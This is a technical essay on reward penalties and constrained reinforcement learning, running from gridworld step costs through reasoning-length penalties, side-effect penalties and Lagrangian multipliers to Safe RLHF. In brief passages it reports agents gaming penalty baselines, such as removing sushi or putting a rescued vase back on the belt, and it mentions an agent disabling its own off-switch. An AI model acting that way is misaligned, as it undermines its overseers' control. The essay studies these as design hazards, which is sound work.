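The effect of an action cost on the optimal policy is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts at the bottom left. The top-right square is an exit that gives +1, the square below it is an exit that gives −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Every step has the same cost, and there is no discounting.

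Two routes to the +1 exit are equally short. One goes up the left side and along the top, and the other goes along the bottom and up the third column, beside the −1 exit.

A hint in *Exercise 17.7*, which accompanies the chapter, explains why the best policy changes at sharp thresholds. The value of any fixed policy is a straight line in the step cost. It equals the chance of ending at +1, minus the chance of ending at −1, minus the cost times the average number of steps. The best policy at each cost is the one with the highest line, so it changes where two lines cross. Solving the equations exactly gives these results for an agent at the start.

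| Step cost | Runs ending at −1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.0274 | 0% | 7.68 |
| 0.0274 to 0.0850 | 1.4% | 6.68 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 2.7% | 6.36 |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | 3.6% | 6.33 |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | 18.9% | 5.91 |
| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | 79.4% | 5.13 |
| Above 1.6497 | 89.0% | 5.02 |

Below the first threshold, an agent that slips into the square beside the −1 exit pushes against the inner wall until another slip carries it up or down, so it never ends at −1. Above the threshold, the agent in that square heads straight up and risks slipping sideways into the exit. Measured from the start square, heading up lowers the expected exit reward by 0.0274 and saves 1.00 steps on average, so it becomes worthwhile once the step cost passes 0.0274.

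When the penalty per step reaches 0.7311, the agent starts to leave the first square along the bottom row instead of up the safer left side. Above 1.6497, the penalty is large enough that the agent takes the nearest exit from almost everywhere, even though that exit gives −1. If each step instead earned a small reward, the agent would avoid both exits forever.

Two more thresholds change the optimal action only in squares that an agent beginning at the start square does not reach at those action costs. At a cost of 0.0221, an agent in the bottom right corner stops pushing against the bottom edge and heads left, risking a slip into the −1 exit above the corner. At 0.0448, an agent one square to the left of the corner stops taking the long way round and goes up past the −1 exit.

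The exact solution matches the chapter's thresholds of 0.0221 and 0.0850, but gives 0.4526 instead of 0.4278 and 1.6497 instead of 1.6284. Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, repeat the chapter's figures. For the highest range, the notes also show an agent beside the −1 exit still heading for +1, which is best only up to 1.6497.

A designer who adds a step cost only to make the agent hurry would probably accept the policy for a cost of 0.1 and reject the one for a cost of 1. The higher cost shortens runs by less than half a step on average, but raises the share that end at −1 from 2.7 to 18.9 per cent.

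### How long should a model think?

Language models that reason before answering face a similar trade, since more reasoning usually makes a correct answer likelier but every token costs time and money. Suppose that the chance of a correct answer after L tokens of reasoning is

1 − exp(−L/k)

where k is larger for harder questions. Another token adds about (1/k) exp(−L/k) to that chance. The best length is the point where this gain has fallen to the price c:

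L = k log(1/(kc))

The accuracy at that length is 1 − kc. If kc is 1 or more, the penalty for even the first token exceeds the accuracy it adds, so the best policy produces no thinking tokens. The table compares an easy question (k = 1,000) with a hard one (k = 4,000).

| Price per token | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,303 | 90% | 3,665 | 60% |
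| 0.0002 | 1,609 | 80% | 893 | 20% |
| 0.00025 | 1,386 | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0005 | 693 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The assumed curve is close to what Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on mathematics problems and made it answer at once. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, it still solved over 90 per cent with the first three quarters of that reasoning, about 75 per cent with the first half, and nearly 50 per cent with the first quarter. If the full reasoning is 2.3 times k, the formula predicts 91, 76 and 49 per cent. They also found that cutting the reasoning short turned some wrong answers into right ones, an effect the formula leaves out.

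With a single per-token penalty, the model gives up on hard questions first. At a penalty of 0.0002, it already uses fewer tokens on the hard question than on the easy one, and at 0.00025 it uses none on the hard question. If the designer really needs to save tokens and values all correct answers equally, they should want this, because the same tokens produce more correct answers on other questions. If the penalty is only there to stop the model from rambling, giving up on hard questions is an unintended change.

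A designer can avoid lower accuracy on harder questions by reducing the penalty per token for them. With a penalty of 0.1/k, both questions reach 90 per cent accuracy, using 2,303 tokens for the easier one and 9,210 for the harder one. A uniform penalty of about 0.000033 uses the same total number of tokens and gives accuracies of about 97 and 87 per cent, which is slightly better on average. The lower penalty for hard questions therefore makes sense only if the designer values answers to hard questions more than answers to easy ones.

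### Length penalties in experiments

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, compared a uniform length penalty with one that depends on the question's difficulty. Under the uniform penalty, a correct answer earned 1 minus a fixed amount per token, and a wrong answer earned 0. Their own method compares an answer's length only with other correct answers to the same question, and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that were correct. Questions the model rarely solves therefore carry almost no length penalty.

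Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use a length penalty in which each extra token reduces the reward by less as the answer gets longer. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1 + α/L^γ. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, shortening an answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to the reward, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds 0.008. They compared this with an earlier penalty that standardises lengths within each question and so applies equal pressure to short and long answers.

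The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and AIME (a mathematics competition). The changes for Peng and colleagues are measured against a model trained without a length penalty, using a slightly different algorithm from the one used for the uniform penalty. Those for Ling and colleagues are measured against the model before training.

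| Penalty and model | Trained on | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (Peng) | Competition problems | −9.0 | −1.7 |
| Uniform, DeepScaleR 1.5B (Peng) | Competition problems | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Difficulty-scaled, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (Peng) | Competition problems | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Difficulty-scaled, DeepScaleR 1.5B (Peng) | Competition problems | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Standardised, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (Ling) | School problems | −3.4 | −6.0 |
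| Falling with length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (Ling) | School problems | −2.5 | +1.0 |

The uniform penalty reduced scores more on easy problems than on hard ones. On the easy problems, it shortened the first model's answers from 1,921 tokens to 421 and lowered its score by nine points. On the competition problems, it shortened them only from 11,202 tokens to 10,160. The standardised penalty reduced scores more on the hard problems.

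The training data may explain both results, since each penalty did the most damage on the kind of problem that the model had not trained on. During training, a shorter answer that is wrong loses the reward for correctness, which limits how far the model shortens its reasoning. Nothing imposes that limit on other kinds of problem, where the model may also shorten its reasoning. A policy that is optimal for a mixture of questions may not be optimal for questions outside it. The evidence is thin, since AIME has only 30 questions and each is worth 3.3 points, but a larger training run also supports this explanation.

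That run comes from *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that Vollmer built alone. One training stage rewarded brevity on a pool of prompts, of which three quarters were formatting and tool-calling tasks, a quarter were mathematics and none were science. After 198 steps, the larger model's instruction-following score had risen from 71 to 84 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, its score had fallen from 52 to 43 per cent and its answers had shrunk to about a fifth of their previous length. Its score on competition mathematics also fell, from 60 to 40 per cent, even though the pool included some mathematics.

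A penalty can also distinguish between parts of one answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a target equal to the median length of the correct answers to a question. An answer that exceeds the target receives a total penalty proportional to the relative excess. The method divides this total among the reasoning steps, giving a larger share to steps that did little to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. A step that restates earlier work therefore receives a larger penalty than one that makes progress.

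Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in this way improved from 47.7 to 53.4 per cent, and its average answer shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.2 to 66.8 per cent, and its average answer shrank from 8,283 tokens to 4,072. Fixed token budgets cut the larger model's answers to about 3,260 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 59.0 per cent. The best competing method did almost as well, with 66.7 per cent accuracy at 4,573 tokens. The trained models also received further training on correct answers, so comparing them with the original models doesn't show that the length penalty raised accuracy.

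When no program can check the answer, a length penalty needs another safeguard. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. An answer may be short because the shopper's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular search, and a uniform penalty rewards both. The training method therefore compares lengths only among answers that pass a quality threshold. It also multiplies the quality score by a discount for excess length, so a bad answer cannot score well just by being short. Compared with training on quality alone, the full method raised the quality score from 73.2 to 78.6 per cent and cut the median reasoning length from 62 tokens to 14.

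### The length reward in Metis-1.6

Vollmer traces a later loss of accuracy in Metis-1.6 to how the training algorithm compares answers. The model writes a group of 16 answers to each prompt. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and 1 − λ otherwise, with λ = 0.5. As in GRPO, training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

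Let p be the share of answers that are correct and q the share of correct answers that are short. The average reward is

p [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = p [1 − λ(1 − q)]

A long correct answer earns 1 − λ, so its advantage is negative when

p > (1 − λ) / [1 − λ(1 − q)]

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are correct, six short and six long. The average reward is 9/16 = 0.5625, so the advantage is +0.4375 for a short correct answer, −0.0625 for a long correct answer and −0.5625 for a wrong answer. If only eight are correct, again split evenly, the average reward is 0.375 and a long correct answer has an advantage of +0.125. Training therefore makes long correct answers more likely on a hard prompt and less likely on an easy one.

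Vollmer describes this as a sign inversion caused by subtracting the mean. But subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The group average includes the answer's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by 15/16 in a group of 16 but does not change its direction. Ling and colleagues average only the rewards of the other answers, which removes that factor. The subtraction makes learning less noisy without changing the optimum or the average path towards it.

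The reward itself causes this. When the average reward exceeds 0.5, a long correct answer earns less reward than the model's typical answer, so shifting probability away from it raises the expected reward. A smaller λ raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.95, which a group can exceed only if all 16 answers are correct.

The penalty on long reasoning also changes which policy is best. Suppose the labels "short" and "long" are fixed, and that short reasoning gives a correct answer 60 per cent of the time and long reasoning 95 per cent. Short reasoning then earns 0.60 on average, while long reasoning earns only 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Long reasoning earns more only if it more than doubles the chance of a correct answer, a condition few designers would knowingly accept.

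In Metis-1.6, however, the labels are not fixed, because the median changes as the model does. If every correct answer to a prompt has the same length, none exceeds the median and all receive a reward of 1, whether they are 300 tokens long or 3,000. Short answers are therefore not needed to reach the highest average reward. But as long as lengths vary, the longer half of the correct answers earns less, so training favours the shorter half, the median falls, and answers that counted as short become long. This pressure towards brevity has no natural stopping point, and answer length depends more on how training proceeds than on which policy is optimal.

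Standard GRPO would also divide by the group's standard deviation. As with a KL penalty in the reward, the penalty would then act at full strength on prompts where every answer is correct, even with a tiny λ. Vollmer avoids this by dividing by a single value for the whole batch.

Peng and colleagues raise a related objection to their uniform penalty. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, with an average length of 1,000 tokens, subtracting the group average in effect compares each correct answer's length with 250 tokens, because wrong answers count as zero. They argue that this punishes correct answers too heavily, but again, subtracting the average cannot be the cause. Their remedy works because it makes the length penalties among correct answers cancel out, so on average length no longer narrows the reward gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. This changes the objective in a way a designer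 who puts correctness first would want.

Vollmer's remedy replaces any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero. This changes the average gradient but only partly protects long answers, because raising the probability of short ones still leaves less probability for the rest. In the example with 12 correct answers, if the model chooses directly between the three kinds of answer, one small step of exact gradient training lowers the probability of a long correct answer by about a third less with the remedy than without it.

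The table shows results for the Metis-1.6 model trained with this reward on mathematics and science. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

| Training step | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
| 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

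By step 78, the average share of correct answers in a group had passed 56.7 per cent, and the easier prompts were above the two-thirds threshold. Vollmer argues that short reasoning was not the problem, because answers at step 40 were short and still scored well. But answers at step 78 were another 40 per cent shorter, so they may have become too short, an outcome this reward leads to. Vollmer used the remedy in later runs on other tasks but did not repeat this run with it, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline the remedy would have prevented.

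### Charging for side effects

The penalties so far apply only to things the designer thought to measure. An agent can also do damage that nobody listed, such as knocking over a vase on its way across a room. Two general penalties are meant to cover such cases by reducing the reward when options are lost.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the current state with a baseline state, which represents how things would be without the agent's interference. The reachability of state s from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor. It is zero if no route exists. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

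average over s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

For example, a vase can be in its place, moved aside or broken. Each change takes one step, γ = 0.9, and the baseline is the untouched vase. If the agent moves the vase, only the original state becomes harder to reach, by 0.1, so the penalty, averaged over the three states, is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If the agent breaks it, the reachability of the original state falls by 1 and that of the moved state by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The agent therefore needs a much larger reward to justify breaking the vase than moving it, even though the designer never specified that vases matter.

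The choice of baseline can create unintended incentives. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it, while the agent has an unrelated goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat the sushi, because the penalty, which was meant to prevent interference, made interfering the best policy.

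Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the reason to take the sushi but creates another problem. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

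Krakovna and colleagues avoided both outcomes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline also removes the incentive to undo effects that the designer would want undone. An agent that opens a door to go out has no reason to close it afterwards, because the open door is now part of the baseline.

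Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use the same step-by-step comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, but measure how well the agent could pursue other goals. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return that the agent could get on the i-th of these after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

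sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, do nothing), which puts it on a standard scale. In one of their grid worlds, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, from which the agent can never move it again. An agent with no penalty took that route, while the penalised agent took a longer one that left the crate movable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many side effects in much larger worlds, with only a modest loss on the main task.

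Because of the absolute value, this penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch can achieve more afterwards, so this penalty discourages doing so, while relative reachability would not. It also discourages harmless gains, such as picking up a useful tool. Both penalties depend on what "do nothing" means. For an agent driving a car round a bend, doing nothing leads to a crash, so ordinary steering counts as a large effect. If the penalty weight is too high, the best policy may be to let the car crash.

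## Safety costs as a price or as a limit

The weight on a penalty is a price, and an agent that stands to gain enough reward will pay it. A price suits effort or answer length, but for harm a designer may want a limit that no reward can buy off. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a safety cost c(s, a), which records harm or risk at each step separately from the base reward, and a limit d on the expected total. If J(π) is the expected discounted base reward of policy π and C(π) is its expected discounted cost, the problem is to

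maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The optimum is the best policy among those that meet the limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

To solve such a problem, researchers usually write down its Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [C(π) − d]

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises the ordinary reward r − λc. A fixed penalty is therefore a Lagrangian whose multiplier never changes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint.

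Suppose a delivery robot loses 10 points per collision. If driving faster earns 11 more points for each extra collision it causes, the best policy drives faster, however many collisions that means. If collisions are instead limited to one per 1,000 deliveries, with no points lost for each one, the best policy can't exceed that rate for any number of extra points. Below the limit, though, collisions don't reduce the score, so a policy that causes half the permitted number could be improved by doubling them for even a tiny gain in speed.

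### Two actions and one limit

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action B, which has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3. If the agent plays A with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy within the limit plays A 30 per cent of the time.

With a fixed weight λ, the score is p(1 − λ), and no value of λ makes the policy the designer wants the only optimal one. If λ is below 1, the best policy always plays A and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the best policy always plays B and gives up reward that the limit allows. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores zero, so the 30 per cent mixture ties with always A and always B.

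At the right price, λ = 1, the Lagrangian still gives the right value. Its maximum over policies is 1 − 0.7λ for λ up to 1 and 0.3λ beyond that, so the lowest maximum is 0.3, which is the reward of the constrained optimum. This agreement is called strong duality. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example to show that strong duality does not guarantee safety, because some of the policies that tie at the right price break the limit. The best policy under a limit may have to be a mixture, whereas a fixed reward never requires one.

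A KL penalty removes the tie, because its entropy bonus favours mixtures. If the reference policy plays A and B equally often and β = 0.1, a fixed λ of about 1.085 makes the 30 per cent mixture the only optimum. With β = 0.001, the required λ is about 1.0009. A weight of 0.99 then makes the agent play A almost always, and a weight of 1.01 makes it play A almost never. A fixed weight can therefore work for a language model with a KL penalty, but it must be set very precisely when β is small.

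### Updating the multiplier while the agent acts

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in an ordinary monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them. From this middle area it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing each option half the time meets both requirements exactly.

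The designer might instead give a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little time for the regions. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot settles in the first region forever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights. In the two-action example, the update after each step is

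λ ← max(0, λ + η [cost − 0.3])

where η is a small step size. While λ is below 1, the agent plays A and λ rises by 0.7η per step. While λ is above 1, it plays B and λ falls by 0.3η. The rises and falls balance when the agent plays A three times in ten. The multiplier is a running record of how far the agent has exceeded its allowance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, this procedure meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and that the average reward comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes if η is small enough. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions. At any one moment the agent's policy is either always A or always B, so a designer who stops the updates and keeps the latest policy gets one of these two, and both are wrong. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a single policy that takes the multipliers as inputs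 along with the state, and continue the updates after training. In a simulation with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the robot's time, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

Other methods add the running total of the safety cost to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two of them. The earlier method sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its cost budget, which aims to prevent any breach. The newer one subtracts the change in a potential function of the running total from the reward at each step. These penalties telescope, as in potential-based shaping, but the potential keeps growing with the overrun, so a policy that keeps adding to the overrun keeps losing reward.

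A long-run average works well for monitoring, because a robot can make up missed time later. It works less well for harm, because later good behaviour does not undo an injury.

### When a large enough penalty suffices

If the limit in the two-action example is 0 instead of 0.3, the constrained optimum is to always choose B, and every weight above 1 produces it. Massiani and colleagues proved a general version of this for deterministic environments where the agent must never enter a failure state and where failure, once unavoidable, happens within some fixed time. In these environments, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

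The required penalty can be large if failure takes time. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot drives along a shelf, and a badly designed reward gives −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 per unit of time while falling off it. The robot is penalised for failure only when it hits the ground. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and rewards discounted by a factor of e per unit of time, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so they advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which here is going over the edge.

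The result does not extend to limits above zero, as the two-action example shows. If chance makes some risk unavoidable, no policy can meet a limit of zero, and Massiani and colleagues expect that penalizing failure will harm performance. They also leave open whether the guarantee still holds when a neural network only approximates the policy.

A fixed weight can enforce a limit above zero if it applies only to the excess. The score in the two-action example then becomes

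p − λ max(0, p − 0.3)

For any λ above 1, the best p is exactly 0.3, because the penalty applies to the policy's average cost and so, like an entropy bonus, depends on the policy. If the designer instead penalizes each play of A for its own excess of 0.7, the agent again plays only A or only B, and it switches from A to B at λ = 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

### How training finds the multiplier

In most tasks, nobody knows the right multiplier in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls adjusting it during training often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the policy on r − λc with ordinary reinforcement learning and update λ more slowly:

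λ ← max(0, λ + η [C(π) − d])

The multiplier rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each new value. Tessler and colleagues proved that the process converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that training to reduce the cost cannot get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit.

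The method was tested on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25 per cent. The table gives torque and reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
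| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed weight had very different effects on different robots, while the learned multiplier brought most of them close to the limit. However, the multiplier left three robots slightly above the limit and failed badly on the walker. With no penalty, the walker met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward, so the multiplier should have gone to zero. The only other fixed weight tested was 0.00001, which never met the limit, so a weight between that and 0.1 might have matched the learned multiplier.

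### Why training breaks the limit

A learned multiplier usually starts too low, and the policy breaks the limit until the multiplier catches up. The multiplier then tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the step size is 1, and the cost in three successive rounds is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Starting from zero, the multiplier goes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. It is at its highest just as the cost reaches the limit, so the cost keeps falling and the agent earns less reward than the limit allows. The multiplier then declines until the cost rises above the limit again.

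Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The standard update is integral control, which reacts to the sum of past errors. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its trend. With a proportional term of strength 1, the multiplier in the example is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so it is already falling when the cost reaches the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, the standard update made the cost oscillate throughout training. The new terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

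Damping also helps with the two-action problem. If the agent adjusts p in very small steps, the standard update makes p and λ circle around 0.3 and 1 without settling. Adding a proportional term makes them spiral in to those values, so the designer can stop training and keep a policy that plays A 30 per cent of the time.

Even a damped multiplier adjusts only after harm has occurred. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constrained problem concerns only the final policy, whereas the agent accumulates the costs of every policy it tries during training. Its method computes each update as if the policy were slightly worse than it appears, which gives rare unsafe actions more influence. This reduced failures during training on several simulated control tasks. Such failures matter most when a robot learns in the real world. A language model that writes a harmful answer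 during training usually harms nobody, because only a program processes the answer.

### What a limit on average cost misses

Suppose policy X has a cost of 1 in every run. Policy Y has no cost in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Both average 1, so a limit on expected cost treats them alike. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, consider three stricter kinds of limit:

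- A worst-case limit forbids any run from costing more than a set amount. With that amount at 1, it rules out Y.
- A chance limit allows only a certain share of runs to exceed the amount. If the share is 1 per cent, Y passes, because the limit ignores how bad the rare run is.
- A limit on expected excess averages the cost above the set amount. This is 0 for X and 0.999 for Y, so a limit of 0.5 rules out Y.

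All three require the agent to know its cost so far, so Jiang and colleagues add the running cost to the state. They then penalise each run that exceeds the set amount by λ times its total cost. Suppose that amount is 5, and the best average reward is 10 without any limit and 6 for a policy that never exceeds 5. Exceeding 5 can raise the average reward by at most 4, and each run that exceeds it loses at least 5λ. The optimal policy therefore exceeds it in at most 4/(5λ) of runs, or 1 per cent if λ is 80. This guarantees the limit but not the best reward under it, because a smaller penalty might be enough.

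Changing the limit does not correct errors in the cost signal. If the signal misses some kind of harm, the policy is not penalised for that harm at any value of the multiplier λ. Raising λ can make the policy less safe by moving it from harm that the signal detects to harm that it misses. If the signal marks harmless behaviour as harmful, the agent gives up reward for no gain in safety. Both errors are likely when another model supplies the cost, as in most constrained training of language models.

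### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied constrained reinforcement learning to training language models on human judgements. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Separating the two rankings raised agreement between workers from about 62 per cent to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety. From these data they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

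Safe RLHF starts from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to guarantee, it limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. This matters because costs can be negative, so very safe answers to some questions can offset a harmful answer to another. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, an open language model, and ran for three rounds, with prompts that had elicited harmful responses added from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. Both the new data and the constraint contributed to these gains.

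A better test of the multiplier compares it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more improved safety at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4. Because training included a KL penalty, a suitable fixed weight might in principle have had the same optimum as the learned multiplier. The experiment shows only that none of the seven weights tested matched its results.

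### Successors to Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the basic design to models that also take images. It divides the combined reward and cost by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the updates steady, and includes a KL penalty in both. If the KL terms in the reward and the cost are equal, the KL penalty keeps its full strength as λ rises, while the weight on the base reward shrinks. At λ = 3, helpfulness counts a quarter as much against the KL penalty as at λ = 0, which a designer could easily overlook.

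*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses Safe RLHF's reward and cost models but sets a maximum for the multiplier. This makes training easier to analyse, but once the multiplier reaches its maximum, the limit on safety cost becomes a price again. In the two-action example, the policy always chooses A if the maximum is below 1.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to robots controlled by models that process images and language. It argues that a fixed penalty can still favour high-reward actions that exceed the cost limit. It trains with GRPO, normalising the reward and the cost separately before combining them with a learned multiplier. The robot practises in a learned simulation, where exceeding the limit does no damage.

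Other successors replace the limit on average cost or the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO reduces the constrained problem to supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost when the model answers.

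*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the learned multiplier, replacing it with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, exceeding the limit can raise the reward by at most R, so a weight of R/ε keeps the excess to at most ε. In practice, the paper uses a moderate weight chosen by experiment, and the limit still applies to the average cost, not to each response.

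Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with one trained only on labels, using 2,500 examples. The original model learns from comparisons as well as labels, and six responses to a prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six labels. It can therefore give a safe response a positive cost because the other responses were safer. In one case, it flagged advice to call a locksmith.

They ran both cost models on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF language model. The old model accepted 94 as safe. The new one accepted 786, of which human experts confirmed 714, so about one in eleven of the responses it accepted was unsafe. The old model had rejected more than 600 safe responses, although Dai and colleagues had measured its accuracy at about 85 to 96 per cent on their own data. Accuracy on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another.

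In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new language model won 59 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, it gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF 22, but Pandit and colleagues used the new cost model to judge the responses. They also changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the results don't show whether the fixed penalty is better than a learned multiplier.

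### Choosing between a limit and a price

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their reasons is the problem in the two-action example, which can be worse when the system cannot mix its options. They give a simple problem in which no fixed weight makes the desired solution best, or even tied for best, but a damped multiplier finds it.

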